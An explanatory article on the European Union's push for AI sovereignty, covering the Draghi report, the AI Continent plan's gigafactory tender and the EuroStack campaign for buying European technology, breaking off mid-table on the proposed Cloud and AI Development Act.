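# The European Union's bid for AI sovereignty: the Draghi report, the AI Continent plan and EuroStack

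## Europe's dependence on foreign AI and the Draghi report

AI sovereignty is the ability to build, run and control the artificial intelligence one relies on, without a foreign government or firm being able to cut it off or dictate its terms. The European Union, a bloc of 27 countries with a common market of about 440 million consumers, is far from having it. Its companies and public offices mostly use AI models from American developers, and mostly run them on servers that American companies own, with chips that American firms design and Asian factories make. The EU depends less on China for AI, though it relies heavily on Chinese minerals.

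Since 2024 the EU has been trying to reduce its dependence on foreign AI. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank and former prime minister of Italy, framed the debate in the European Commission's *The future of European competitiveness* (2024), usually known as the Draghi report. In April 2025 the Commission, the EU's executive, published the AI Continent Action Plan, through which it hopes to finance very large computing sites. Outside the EU institutions, a coalition of researchers and companies has campaigned for EuroStack, a programme to build and buy European technology.

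### The stack and who decides about it

People in the industry call the layers that an AI service depends on a "stack". Energy and raw materials are at the bottom. Above them are chips, data centres and networks, cloud computing (processing power and software that customers rent over the internet), data, AI models and applications. A foreign supplier at one layer can expose a service to foreign pressure even if the layers above it are European. For example, a French chatbot that runs on rented American servers is exposed to decisions made in the United States.

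Europe's position varies between layers of the AI supply chain. It is the world's largest gas importer, and its industrial electricity costs two to three times as much as America's. It accounts for around 10% of global chip supply, down from 20% in the 1990s, according to Part B of the Draghi report. It does well in sensors, car chips and Dutch chip-making equipment, while America specialises in chip design, and South Korea, Taiwan and China in manufacturing. American companies dominate cloud computing and AI models. Europe is stronger in public supercomputing. EuroHPC, a joint body of the EU and participating states, had three machines in the world's top ten in 2024, although scientists used them more than AI companies did.

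EU institutions and national governments share power over these matters. The Commission proposes EU laws and enforces competition rules. Ministers from the member states, meeting in the Council, and the elected European Parliament then amend and adopt the laws, a process that took 19 months on average in the first half of the 2019–2024 term. National governments control taxes, pensions, schools and most public spending. The EU's budget is just over 1% of the bloc's GDP, against close to 50% for national budgets together. Member states and Parliament agree it for seven years at a time (the present one ends in 2027), and farm policy and aid to poorer regions take more than 60% of it. Draghi estimates that the money typically reaches recipients nearly five years after officials conceive a programme. To raise tens of billions for AI, the Commission therefore has to attract private investors,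 persuade national treasuries to contribute or get permission to borrow.

### From weak productivity to an investment gap

European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen asked Draghi in September 2023 to write his report. The Commission says she was responding to slowing productivity, demographic change, rising energy costs and tougher global competition. Draghi gets to AI only after several steps in his argument.

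Draghi begins with labour productivity, or output per hour worked. Europe's was 22% of the American level in 1945 and 95% in 1995, but has since fallen below 80%. Workforce growth can no longer make up for this, because the workforce is projected to be shrinking by close to 2 million people a year by 2040. If productivity keeps growing at 0.7% a year, its average rate since 2015, the economy will stay roughly the same size until 2050.

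Draghi blames the reversal on digital technology. According to Part A of his report, productivity outside the main information-technology sectors grew by 0.8% a year in the United States between 2000 and 2019, against 0.6% in a sample of ten EU countries. Adding the missing EU countries closes most of that difference. The overall gap therefore comes mainly from Europe's weaker technology sector. Car makers have dominated Europe's list of top research spenders for two decades, while the American leaders moved from cars and drugs to software and hardware and then to digital services. European investment stays in mature industries, which grow slowly, and companies have little reason to invest elsewhere. No EU company built from scratch in the last fifty years has reached a stock-market value above €100 billion, while all six American companies worth more than €1 trillion started in that period.

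Draghi calls for at least €750–800 billion of additional investment a year from 2025 to 2030 to break the circle and to pay for decarbonisation and defence. That equals 4.4–4.7% of the EU's 2023 GDP and would raise investment from about 22% of GDP to about 27%. The Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for rebuilding Europe after the Second World War, came to 1–2% of GDP.

Most of the investment Draghi called for would go to areas other than AI. As much as €450 billion of it would go to the energy transition, as the Energy Institute pointed out. A Commission estimate, which the ECB (2024) cited three months before the report, put the extra investment needed to meet the EU's digital targets at around €125 billion a year, or roughly a sixth of Draghi's total. Those targets include fibre and 5G networks, so AI's share is smaller still.

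### The figures on AI

The numbers that Draghi gives for AI and cloud in Part B describe the position in 2024 or earlier.

| Measure | EU | United States | China | Date and origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation models developed | not stated | 73% | 15% | Models since 2017 |
| Share of the EU cloud market | under 16% | 65% (Amazon, Microsoft, Google) | not stated | EU share for 2021; chart data from the research firm IDC, 2024 |
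| Venture capital invested in AI | $8 billion | $68 billion | $15 billion | Estimates for 2023 |
| Funding of the top AI start-ups worldwide | 6% | 61% | 17% | No year given |
| Investment in cutting-edge generative AI | €0.2 billion | $21.5 billion | not stated | OECD estimate, no year given |

The model count in the first row is the weakest evidence because it gives a small research project the same weight as a market leader. The investment figures are more informative. The OECD estimates that American investment in generative AI is about 100 times Europe's.

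Draghi reports that founders in Europe started 147 "unicorns", start-ups later valued above $1 billion, between 2008 and 2021, and that 40 of them moved their headquarters abroad, the vast majority to the United States. He argues that national rules divide the European market, which weakens young companies' growth prospects and leads them to seek less money, so the problem is not only a shortage of European capital. If he is right, a public fund for start-ups would leave the divided market that limits their growth in place.

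### What Draghi proposed

Draghi proposes most of his AI measures as part of a new law, an "EU Cloud and AI Development Act". He wants EuroHPC to expand its computing power for training and running AI models, and to open its machines to start-ups. Public centres would charge no fee for computing time but would take share options, royalties or dividends in return, and reinvest the proceeds in new capacity. A "federated" arrangement would combine public machines with private ones. Scale is a difficulty, since Draghi cites estimates that training a single frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) could soon cost $1 billion, and $10 billion by the end of the decade.

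Draghi's second idea is to develop AI for ten particular industries, including cars, robotics, energy, pharmaceuticals and defence. Companies within an industry would pool their data to train specialised models, with EU funding and protection from antitrust action. A "CERN-like" incubator, modelled on the European physics laboratory, would coordinate the work. Draghi reasons that Europe still has the factories and the know-how, so it should own the AI that goes into them. His target is a strong position in AI for such industries within five years. He sets no target for a European rival to the leading general-purpose models, even though he warns about total dependence on foreign ones.

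Draghi criticises two laws, the GDPR, which protects personal data, and the AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to risk. He calls their ambitions "commendable" but says their complexity endangers European developers. National authorities apply the GDPR differently, and the AI Act overlaps with it. He proposes simpler rules for small firms, uniform enforcement, a review of the main AI rules about every three years, and common "sandboxes" in which companies can test new applications under a regulator's supervision.

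Draghi recommends that the EU regularly issue common debt, modelled on the pandemic recovery fund it created in 2020, and spend part of the money on breakthrough research and on infrastructure to bring AI into the economy. His conditions are stricter control of national debts and borrowing only for specific projects.

### Challenge the American cloud or settle for niches?

On cloud computing, Draghi writes in Part A that it is "too late for the EU to try and develop systematic challengers", because the investment would be too large and would draw resources away from fields where Europe has better prospects. He wants Europe to hold on to a secure niche, the "sovereign cloud". European providers would use the latest technology of the hyperscalers, the very large American cloud companies, while keeping encryption and security under European control. Common standards for public purchasing would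 give these providers a market. Everywhere else he favours low trade barriers with the United States, partly to guarantee access to American AI models and processors.

Draghi's suggestion in Part B that cooperation on industrial AI could let European firms compete with the hyperscalers is hard to reconcile with this. But it is an aside, and the same volume describes sovereign clouds as a second-best option, still vulnerable because the underlying technology is foreign. The think tank Centre for European Reform, in *Draghi's plan to rescue the European economy*, likewise took him to mean only a "foothold" in cloud and a lead in selected segments of AI, with most of the effort going into wider use of the technology.

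This programme is modest by the definition of AI sovereignty above. European control of encryption keys stops foreigners from reading the data, but an American supplier could still withdraw the service. Draghi accepts that risk for most of the stack and relies on good relations with the United States to keep it tolerable.

### Objections to the diagnosis

Joint debt drew the quickest opposition. According to the Centre for European Reform, Christian Lindner, then Germany's finance minister, ruled out key parts of the public investment plan almost at once. The broadcaster DW also reported resistance from parties that want fewer common projects and a smaller say for the EU. Draghi's response is that for markets alone to supply the private investment he wants, around 4% of GDP a year, the cost of capital would have to fall by about 2.5 percentage points, and he expects integrated capital markets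 to lower it by substantially less. This is a good case for public money but a weaker one for joint borrowing, since governments with low debts could borrow on their own. For them, the argument has to rest on projects that no single country would fund adequately.

A second dispute is over whether regulation or the fragmented market holds European technology back. Draghi blames both, and counts around 100 technology laws and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. Fragmentation fits the dates better, because the productivity gap began to widen in the mid-1990s, whereas the GDPR has applied only since 2018 and the AI Act entered into force in August 2024, a month before the report. Neither law can have caused Europe to miss the internet, though both may still slow it down now. The Centre for European Reform argues that many recent digital laws, including the AI Act, added to the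 overall burden without removing the differences between national rules. On that view, cutting rules helps only if the remaining ones are the same across the EU.

Other critics think the gap looks larger than it is. Buti, Messori and colleagues, writing in 2025, discuss the fact that total investment has long been higher in the EU than in the United States as a share of GDP. Various commentators concluded that Europe should shift money from traditional to innovative investment instead of adding so much more. Draghi's comparison leaves out housing, and on that narrower measure American private investment is ahead, mainly because of computing equipment, software and intellectual property. His own evidence therefore suggests that the composition of investment matters at least as much as the amount, which supports the critics' case. The gap in living standards also depends on how it is measured.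 At constant prices, the EU's total output went from about 15% below America's in 2002 to 30% below in 2023. Per person and adjusted for purchasing power, the gap was large throughout but barely changed, going from 31% to 34%.

These criticisms do little to weaken the Draghi report's diagnosis on AI. The Martens Centre's *Is Draghi Right* (2025) also treats weak high-tech investment as the key reason growth per person differs between the EU and the United States. The critics mostly dispute how much new money Europe needs and who should borrow it.

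### What became of the report

In Brussels on 16 September 2025, Draghi said that Europe "finds itself in an even more difficult situation". According to Agence Europe, he blamed dependencies it had not reduced, instability in trade and geopolitics, and the EU's own slowness. Estimated investment needs had also risen. LaPresse (2025) reported that he cited a new ECB estimate of almost €1.2 trillion a year for 2025–2031. The public share had increased from 24% to 43%, or about €510 billion a year, mainly because governments pay for defence.

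Several groups track the Draghi reforms, and their totals differ because they count different things. EPIC, the Brussels think tank behind *Competitiveness the European Way* (2026), found 11.2% of measures complete in September 2025, according to Eunews (2025). By July 2026 its data showed 16% fully implemented, 26% partly implemented and 42% under way, according to *The Draghi report, two years on*, written for Spain's central bank (Díez Catalán, 2026). "Under way" means political backing without a binding rule or a working instrument. The most recent count, from the Joint European Disruptive Initiative (JEDI) in September 2026, scores only execution, which it puts at 26% overall and 25% for defence, space and AI together. JEDI found none of the thirty key policies fully carried out, according to *EU falls short on Draghi reform agenda, new report shows* (Vasques, 2026).

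Which measures have been implemented matters more than the exact percentage. Institut Montaigne (2026), a French think tank, put implementation at 30%, using a weighted count that gives credit for partial steps. Two-thirds of that progress came from measures the Commission could take alone. Of the more ambitious reforms, which need both Parliament and the member states, it found only 3% fully implemented. Díez Catalán sees reform moving where governments share a sense of urgency, as in defence, and places digitalisation and energy among the areas where there are only good intentions. Lack of money explains some of the slow progress, but not most of it, since by his grouping 53% of the Draghi report's 176 proposals need no new public investment.

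Easing the rules is one of the cheap reforms, and the Commission has pursued it with some energy. In the foreword to the European Commission's 2025 report on simplification, von der Leyen credits the agenda's momentum to Draghi and to Enrico Letta, another former Italian prime minister, who had reported on the single market. Draghi continued to criticise the rules at the anniversary conference, where he called the AI Act another source of uncertainty, according to SGH Warsaw School of Economics' *Draghi softens criticism of the European Commission* (2025). In November 2025 the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a set of amendments that would postpone the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and loosen parts of the GDPR. In March 2026 national leaders approved a roadmap with a year-end deadline for key reforms, including simplification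 packages, as Vasques reported. The roadmap also includes "EU Inc.", a single set of company rules that a start-up could use across the bloc. EU Inc. comes closer than the omnibus to addressing the divided national markets that Draghi blamed for driving founders abroad. Delaying the AI Act would spare developers some cost but leave those markets as divided as before.

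## The AI Continent plan, InvestAI and the gigafactories

Draghi wanted EuroHPC to expand its computing power and open it to start-ups. The Commission took up the idea within months, on a larger scale. At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, von der Leyen launched InvestAI, an initiative to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for "AI gigafactories", computing sites big enough to train frontier models. The AI Continent Action Plan followed in April. It covers five areas: computing infrastructure, access to data, the use of AI in important industries, skills, and simpler application of the AI Act. The gigafactories belong to the first area and are by far the plan's most expensive project.

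Europe already has 19 AI factories, supercomputing centres that offer free support to start-ups and small firms. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU) oversees them. Their most powerful supercomputer is JUPITER in Germany, which was among the world's top ten in November 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026).

### What the €200 billion consists of

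The European AI Champions Initiative, a group of private companies and investors, pledged €150 billion of the €200 billion, according to *Who Controls Europe’s AI Future?* (2026), an analysis by the digital policy think tank Open Future. The Commission was to contribute the other €50 billion through InvestAI.

The public funding that followed was much smaller. In January 2026 the Council adopted Regulation 2026/150, which gave EuroHPC the legal power to support gigafactories. Open Future puts the EU contribution under the regulation at up to €4.12 billion, all of it redirected from existing programmes for research, digital technology and network infrastructure. When the tender opened in July, the EU firmly committed only €1 billion, which national governments must at least match. Together, the two minimum contributions equal 1% of the sum announced in Paris.

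Von der Leyen presented InvestAI as a partnership with private investors, so a small public share does not by itself break a promise. The €20 billion for gigafactories is more awkward because the Commission at first appeared committed to a fund of that size and then gradually scaled back its contribution, as Bertuzzi reported in *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026).

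### From expressions of interest to a tender

On the day it published the action plan, the Commission invited informal expressions of interest in building gigafactories. By the deadline of 20 June 2025, it had received 76, covering 60 sites in 16 member states, according to its *Overwhelming response as 76 respondents express interest* (2025). The respondents envisaged about €230 billion of investment, more than the whole of InvestAI, but their submissions were not binding.

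The formal tender took another 13 months to open. The Commission first aimed to open it by the end of 2025, according to TelcoTitans' *EC's AI Gigafactory timetable is already slipping*. EuroHPC JU guidance then gave the date as "February 2026 or later". A planned May opening was also delayed, and the call opened on 30 July 2026. By then the Commission had raised the number of sites from four or five to as many as seven, partly to spread them around the EU.

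In June 2026 The Next Web's *The EU’s €20 billion plan for five AI gigafactories is falling apart* reported that about ten bids were expected, although some 70 companies had shown interest. The story matches, and probably derives from, Bloomberg's *EU's AI Data Center Plans Stumble Due to Delays, Funding Issues*, by Kyriasoglou, Volpicelli and Hernanz Lizarraga. People familiar with the private talks told Bloomberg that unclear demand and doubts about when the subsidies would arrive threatened the project.

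The fall to ten is less significant than it looks. Companies had already begun to pool their proposals in national consortia, and The Next Web mentioned a maximum of one bid per country. Ten countries had expressed interest in hosting a site by July, so such a limit would produce roughly ten bids.

The behaviour of individual companies is better evidence of waning enthusiasm. Schwarz Group, the German owner of the supermarket chain Lidl, is building its own data centre south of Berlin without waiting for EU money. Deutsche Telekom's chief executive said the company would take part only if customers in industry and government guaranteed demand. Telefónica, which leads a Spanish consortium, was considering a stake of 10–15%. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI developer Mistral, called it "completely stupid" to plan at national level and wanted a much larger, Europe-wide project.

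### How the public money reaches a site

Regulation 2026/150 allowed the EU to support a gigafactory either by paying part of the equipment cost upfront or by promising to buy computing time once the site was running. The tender uses only the second method. The EU and member states act as anchor customers, buyers who commit in advance so that private investors will finance construction.

Governments first commit to matching the EU's money for a site on their territory. Eighteen member states have signed the joint purchasing agreement. A consortium of companies, investors and public bodies then submits a plan for the whole project. EuroHPC ranks the bids with the help of independent experts, and governments have no role in the evaluation. The highest-ranked bidders get contracts, as far as the budget allows.

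Each contract runs for six and a half years. The consortium raises the capital, buys the chips and has up to 18 months to get the site working. The EU and the governments start paying only once it works, in instalments over five years and at prices the consortium set in its bid. In return, they receive a guaranteed share of the computing time. The consortium covers the building and all the running costs.

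This protects taxpayers, who pay nothing for a site that never opens, but builders must borrow or raise the full cost before the first public payment arrives. A signed EU contract should make lenders more willing, though it covers less than half of the income a site needs.

Public buyers would get managed platforms and ready-made AI services, not only access to bare chips. At a large site, the first contract allots 60% of the computing time to the platforms, where developers build and train models. The other 40% goes to the services, which are for public offices and small firms without their own specialists. At a medium-sized site, the split is half and half.

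Training a frontier model requires a very large block of processors at once, but under these terms the operator only has to make its best efforts to free one up for a public user. A European developer that wanted guaranteed capacity would have to rent it commercially.

### The sums

The amounts and minimum sizes below come from EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026), except the equipment costs, which are calculated from the EU's maximum share.

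| | Medium site | Large site | All seven sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| EU money, phase one | €100 million | €200 million | €1 billion |
| EU money, phase two | up to €400 million | up to €800 million | up to €4 billion |
| EU money, both phases | up to €500 million | up to €1 billion | up to €5 billion |
| Equipment cost at which the EU pays its maximum | €2.9 billion | €5.9 billion | €29.4 billion |
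| Minimum capacity, phase one (H100-equivalents) | 25,000 | 40,000 | 220,000 |
| Minimum capacity, phase two (H100-equivalents) | 75,000 | 100,000 | 600,000 |

Governments must at least match the EU's €5 billion, bringing public funding to at least €10 billion. The Commission expects private investors to add about €20 billion, for a total of about €30 billion.

The EU can pay at most 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment. A large site would therefore need about €5.9 billion of equipment to receive its full €1 billion. EuroHPC JU estimates the investment in a gigafactory at €4–5 billion or more. A large site with €4 billion of equipment would get at most €680 million from the EU, so total EU funding may not reach its €5 billion ceiling. National funding brings the public share to roughly a third of the equipment cost.

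Only the €1 billion for phase one is certain. The €4 billion for phase two depends on the EU's next long-term budget (the MFF), which starts in 2028 and which member states are still negotiating. It also requires a successor to EuroHPC and money in each year's budget. "We cannot pre-empt the decisions about the next MFF," a senior Commission official told Bertuzzi.

Bidders must make a firmer commitment than the EU does. They have to submit a binding roadmap to full size, although their 12 months to expand begin only when the new money is available. Before then, they must decide how much land and grid capacity to secure for an expansion that may never get public funding. Spreading the first €1 billion over seven sites adds to the problem, since that sum would have been enough to pay the EU's maximum share of one large site in both phases.

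### How big the gigafactories would be

EuroHPC measures capacity in H100-equivalents, which allow comparisons between sites with different hardware. One unit is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100, a chip released in 2022. JUPITER has about 24,000. A medium gigafactory must eventually reach 75,000, about three times JUPITER's capacity, and a large one 100,000, about four times.

Press reports often simplified the figure. *EU offers 10 billion euros for seven AI gigafactories* (2026), for example, stated that every site would have at least 100,000 cutting-edge chips. That minimum applies to only three of the seven sites, and it is measured in H100-equivalents rather than physical chips. Newer processors are faster than the H100, so a site can meet the minimum with far fewer than 100,000 of them.

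Part of the confusion comes from the action plan, which promised more than 100,000 advanced processors at each gigafactory. The power figures also conflict. The Next Web described sites of one gigawatt each, but the tender requires capacity for a computing load of 120 megawatts at a medium site and 150 megawatts at a large one.

Phase one is much smaller. A medium site could open with 25,000 H100-equivalents, hardly more than JUPITER has today, and a large one with 40,000. If the next budget provided no money and consortia built only the minimum, Europe would get 220,000 H100-equivalents instead of 600,000. None of the seven sites would then meet the tender's definition of a gigafactory, which requires three to four times as many processors as the largest AI factory has.

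Phase one alone would add about nine times as much public computing capacity in Europe as JUPITER provides. But that capacity would be spread across separate sites, and a developer training one large model needs its processors close together. Consortia may also divide a project between several locations, as long as one eventually has at least 75,000 H100-equivalents.

### Sovereignty conditions and their exceptions

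The tender's sovereignty conditions deal mainly with who runs a site. Each consortium needs a "coordinator", a company or public body established in the EU and controlled by EU owners, which must actually lead the project. The site must be in a member state, and qualified staff inside the EU must do critical work such as system administration and recovery after a failure. Data about the site's operations must stay in the EU, under the law of a member state and beyond the reach of foreign courts and security agencies. A public oversight body must approve substantial changes of ownership.

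A bid is ineligible if its coordinator is under foreign control or if its planned capacity is too small. Evaluators weigh data protection, operational control and plans for European software alongside a bid's other qualities when they score it.

American companies can still take part. Firms from any country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, may join a consortium as long as they do not lead it. Hyperscalers may also be anchor customers. They would keep operational control of the capacity they rent, and the services they run on it "may not be subject to the overall conditions of sovereignty". But the operator must screen all users of the site, including those who come through a hyperscaler.

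The largest gap is in chips. Bidders may propose European processors for phase two if they consider them mature enough, but they don't have to. DW reported that the American companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm have signed letters of intent to supply the consortia. The EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, in *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*, describes the letters as a follow-up to the EU's trade deal with the United States. The tender is stricter about software, with each site expected to run European-controlled cloud and AI software within four years of opening.

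A European operator protects against a foreign owner switching off a running site or handing over its data, but not against an American decision to stop selling the chips. Phase two would require many more chips, and EuroHPC assumes that such equipment has a useful life of about five years, so Europe would depend on American sales again at each replacement.

Officials responded to this when the call opened. One told Bertuzzi that the EU wants to build up its own capacity, but "we want to do some AI right now". Bidders also score points for measures against lock-in, the difficulty of changing suppliers once a site has adopted one company's technology. The officials' argument is reasonable on timing, because no European company makes a comparable chip that a site could install by 2028. But how the EU would move from American chips to European ones remains unclear, since the tender sets no date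 for that.

### Who would use the capacity?

In October 2025, the think tank Interface criticised the Commission for assuming that a shortage of computing power was the main thing holding European AI back. It argued that demand would decide whether the gigafactories succeeded. A site could depend on one or two AI developers with enormous computing needs, as American sites do, or serve many smaller customers. Open Future considers the second model more plausible because Europe has too few developers with such large needs. That model is also harder to finance, because lenders have to count on hundreds of small contracts that do not exist yet.

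Hyperscalers are an obvious way to fill the gap. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) cites the Commission's finding that operators of European data centres often lease new capacity to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, largely because they recover their investment faster that way. The think tank concludes that the customers who make the gigafactories viable will probably include the companies whose dominance the EU wants to reduce. It had warned in February that public money could subsidise these companies' computing costs.

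The present tender provides a smaller subsidy than equipment grants would, because public buyers get computing time for their money and expect a volume discount. But their guaranteed payments still make a site cheaper to finance, which benefits every tenant, including hyperscalers.

The effect on sovereignty is mixed. If Microsoft rented half of a gigafactory and later left, the chips would remain in Europe under a European operator, which is better than today, when American companies own the servers. But the operator would lose half its income, and that risk would make it hesitate to refuse Microsoft anything, whoever owned the site.

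The tender requires bidders with a few dominant customers to present a timetable for attracting more European customers. The Commission is also trying to raise demand directly with its Apply AI Strategy of October 2025, which aims to mobilise about €1 billion for the use of AI in eleven sectors. Open Future thinks this spreads the money too thinly and would choose two or three sectors. Its proposal is close to Draghi's idea of AI for particular industries, though he listed ten. The EU is committing to very large sites before it knows which kinds of computing European industry will pay for, and concentrating the money on fewer sectors would at least show this.

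### The tender in early December 2026

Bids for the large sites closed on 3 December 2026. The original deadline for all seven was 12 November, but Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported on 22 October that EuroHPC had extended it after receiving no bids. The lack of bids was weak evidence of little interest, since bidders for complex contracts often submit in the last few days.

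In the second postponement, on 5 November, EuroHPC moved the deadline for the medium sites to 4 February 2027 to give governments time to finish their budget procedures and commit their share, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). For technical reasons, it also discarded every draft and completed bid in its online system, so bidders had to enter them again.

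Competition for the large sites may be considerable. Germany, Greece, Portugal, Italy and Spain were backing plans for them in July (Haeck, 2026, *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers*), but there are only three contracts. Portugal's bid is for Sines, a deep-water port with undersea cables. The government was offering up to €200 million for computing time there (The Portugal Brief, 2026, *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid*), which is exactly what a large site requires from its host in phase one.

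A Nordic-Baltic group announced its plans on 16 November. Its members are the network supplier Nokia, the telecoms company Telia, the cloud firms Nscale and Verda, and Skeleton (Stan, 2026, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*). Their "AI Gigafactory Northern" would link Oulu in Finland, Iru in Estonia and Valmiera in Latvia with a Swedish site they have yet to choose. In France, the cloud company Scaleway leads a consortium called AION.

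No count of the bids for the large sites was public by 5 December. When EuroHPC launched the call, it planned to choose the winners in early 2027 and expected the sites to begin operating within 18 months (EuroHPC JU, *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026). A medium site that signed its contract in mid-2027 would have until the end of 2028 to open, nearly four years after von der Leyen's announcement in Paris.

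## EuroStack and the push to buy European

Draghi thought it was too late for Europe to challenge the American cloud companies in every part of the market. EuroStack's supporters want Europe to build up its own technology at every layer of the stack, and governments to buy it.

The name EuroStack refers to two projects. *EuroStack* (Bria, Timmers and Gernone, 2025), a report for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, sets out a ten-year investment plan. The other project is an industry initiative that campaigns for public bodies to buy from European technology companies. Its best-known figure is Cristina Caffarra, a competition economist. Both projects go back to an event that Francesca Bria and Caffarra held in Brussels in September 2024 with Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal. Caffarra reviewed the Bertelsmann report, but the two sides later disputed the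 name.

### The Bertelsmann plan

Bria and colleagues divide digital technology into seven layers and propose European infrastructure for each. These are the layers that matter most for AI:

| Layer | Europe's position, according to the report | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Uses about 20% of the world's microchips, makes 9% | New factories and energy-saving designs, using the open RISC-V standard |
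| Cloud | Amazon, Microsoft and Google have almost 70% of the market; the largest European provider has 2% | A network of mid-sized data centres and public supercomputers under European jurisdiction |
| Software | Microsoft, Apple and Google have over 90% of the market for operating systems | Shared public software, including a digital identity wallet and a digital euro |
| Data | No figure | Data pools that companies and public bodies share under common rules |
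| AI models | 70% of foundation models come from the United States, 15% from China | European AI that companies and public offices can use as a service |

RISC-V is an open standard for the basic instructions that a processor executes. Companies can use it to design chips without buying a licence for a foreign firm's standard. Adopting it would remove one dependency, but Europe would still need factories to make the chips and a design that could compete with Nvidia's.

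For the cloud, Bria and colleagues propose a federation of many providers rather than a single European Amazon. The providers would follow common technical standards so that customers could use their data centres like one service. The data pools would work similarly. A hospital could keep control of its records while letting approved developers use them, for example to train a medical model.

The plan would cost €300 billion over ten years, an average of €30 billion a year. The Commission expects all seven gigafactories together to cost about €30 billion. The yearly sum is still modest for seven layers of technology, since Intel's planned chip factory in Germany, which the company postponed in 2024 and later cancelled, would have cost €30 billion by itself. Bria also calls for an EU Sovereign Tech Fund to help European chips, AI clouds and open-source software grow. An independent governance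 body with public and private members would align policies, monitor progress and secure investment.

The timetable is inconsistent. Bria and colleagues want Europe to be a global leader in technology within ten years, but they also expect the programme to take more than a decade to complete, which is easier to believe.

### Where the 80% and the 70% come from

The report's best-known figure, which Bria and colleagues took from Draghi, is that Europe imports over 80% of its digital technology. They don't say whether it measures spending, the number of products or something else, and they apply it to "technologies" in one place and to "infrastructure and technologies" in another. The figure is enough to show that Europe depends heavily on imports, but not which layers are most exposed or what replacing the imports would cost.

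The 70% figure for American AI models comes from a 2023 feasibility study by LEAM, a German initiative for large AI models. Like Draghi's similar figure of 73%, it is a share of the models developed since 2017. On the web page for the report by Bria and colleagues, the Bertelsmann Stiftung changed this to 70% of the models "used globally", which is a different claim. America's share of use may well be higher, since a few American products have very many users.

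The evidence on cloud computing is stronger because it measures market share and shows a trend. According to the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), European providers' share of the EU market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered. Three foreign hyperscalers now have over 70% of the market.

### Customers before subsidies

The EuroStack industry initiative is a response to European providers' loss of customers. In March 2025 about 100 companies and associations, including Airbus and the French cloud provider OVHcloud, asked the Commission in an open letter to formally require public bodies to buy European. They argued that a subsidy can pay for a data centre but cannot supply customers to use it. A long government contract gives a provider income it can borrow against and a reference that helps it win private customers. The gigafactory tender makes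 governments anchor customers for the same reason.

Second, the initiative argues that Europe should connect its existing products before building new ones. European companies sell cloud storage, email, video calls and document editing, but often separately, while Microsoft offers all of them in one package. On its website, the EuroStack movement therefore calls for "federating existing assets" and concentrating on adoption. It adds that AI is not the only way to close the competitiveness gap.

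This plan is cheaper and faster than Bria's, and it would quickly test whether European products are good enough. It does less for layers such as advanced AI chips, where Europe has little to connect and therefore little for guaranteed customers to buy.

### How a ministry buys cloud services

Suppose a health ministry needs a cloud service for hospital records. Under current rules, it publishes a tender and scores the bids on price and quality. It can require encryption and storage inside the EU, but it generally cannot reject a bid just because the bidder is American. The EU and the United States are both party to the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement, which requires equal treatment. An American hyperscaler would have a good chance of winning because it offers more services than most European rivals and the ministry's staff may already use its tools. If the ministry's data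 is already on the hyperscaler's servers, moving it would take time and money.

Bria and colleagues propose a "Europe-first" rule, under which the ministry would buy a European service unless an objective assessment of the risks to Europe's autonomy justified an exception. It might divide the contract between several European companies whose products work together. Officials would have to explain choosing an American bidder, whereas today they would have to explain excluding one. The ministry would also have fewer bids to choose from, and probably more work to fit the parts together.

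### The case against a European preference

Opponents focus on the economic cost of using worse products. Implement Consulting Group's *Clearing the cloud* (2025) warns that an "EU-only" stack would put €800 billion at risk. It estimates that generative AI could raise the EU's annual output by €1.2 trillion after ten years if Europeans have the most powerful tools, but by only €400 billion with weaker ones. Implement had reached the same €1.2 trillion figure in a 2024 study commissioned by Google, which would lose sales under a European preference.

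The estimate also describes a more extreme policy than either EuroStack project proposes. It assumes that all of Europe loses access to advanced AI, whereas a purchasing rule for governments would leave private companies free to buy what they like. Bria and colleagues say complete self-sufficiency is neither feasible nor desirable. But the concern behind the estimate is reasonable. If a tax office has to use a weaker model, taxpayers are worse off, and nobody has shown how quickly guaranteed demand would improve European products.

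A second objection is that the preference is protectionist and invites American retaliation. Supporters reply that the United States has favoured domestic suppliers in federal purchasing since 1933. Their reply is only partly convincing, because the United States waives that rule for many purchases from its partners in the procurement agreement. Retaliation is a serious risk while the gigafactories need American chips. A narrow preference for sensitive public services would be easier to defend than a general one, since the agreement allows exceptions for security and public order.

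Critics also point to Gaia-X, which Germany and France launched in 2020 to connect European cloud providers through common standards. It admitted Amazon, Microsoft and Google as members, and Scaleway, a French founding member, left in 2021. Gaia-X produced specifications and labels for sharing data, but no service that took many customers from the hyperscalers.

EuroStack's supporters have an answer to each of these failures. Purchasing rules would supply the customers that Gaia-X lacked, and they want governance that stops outside companies from capturing shared infrastructure. These answers are stronger for the industry initiative than for the Bertelsmann plan, which again relies on a federation and a body with many different members, since common standards help a ministry only if someone sells a working service that follows them.

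### The technology sovereignty package

The Commission adopted part of this agenda on 3 June 2026. Its technology sovereignty package covers chips, AI, cloud and open-source software and contains two draft laws, according to *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), the European Parliament's summary of the main one. The Chips Act 2.0 is meant to promote investment in advanced semiconductors and create demand for them. The Cloud and AI Development Act, which Draghi had called for, deals with data centres and public purchasing.

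The Cloud and AI Development Act would create four "assurance levels" for cloud services. Public bodies would generally have to buy services that the authorities had recognised as meeting one of these levels.

| Level | How providers qualify | Main condition | Could American companies qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Self-assessment | Data stays on infrastructure in the EU | Yes |
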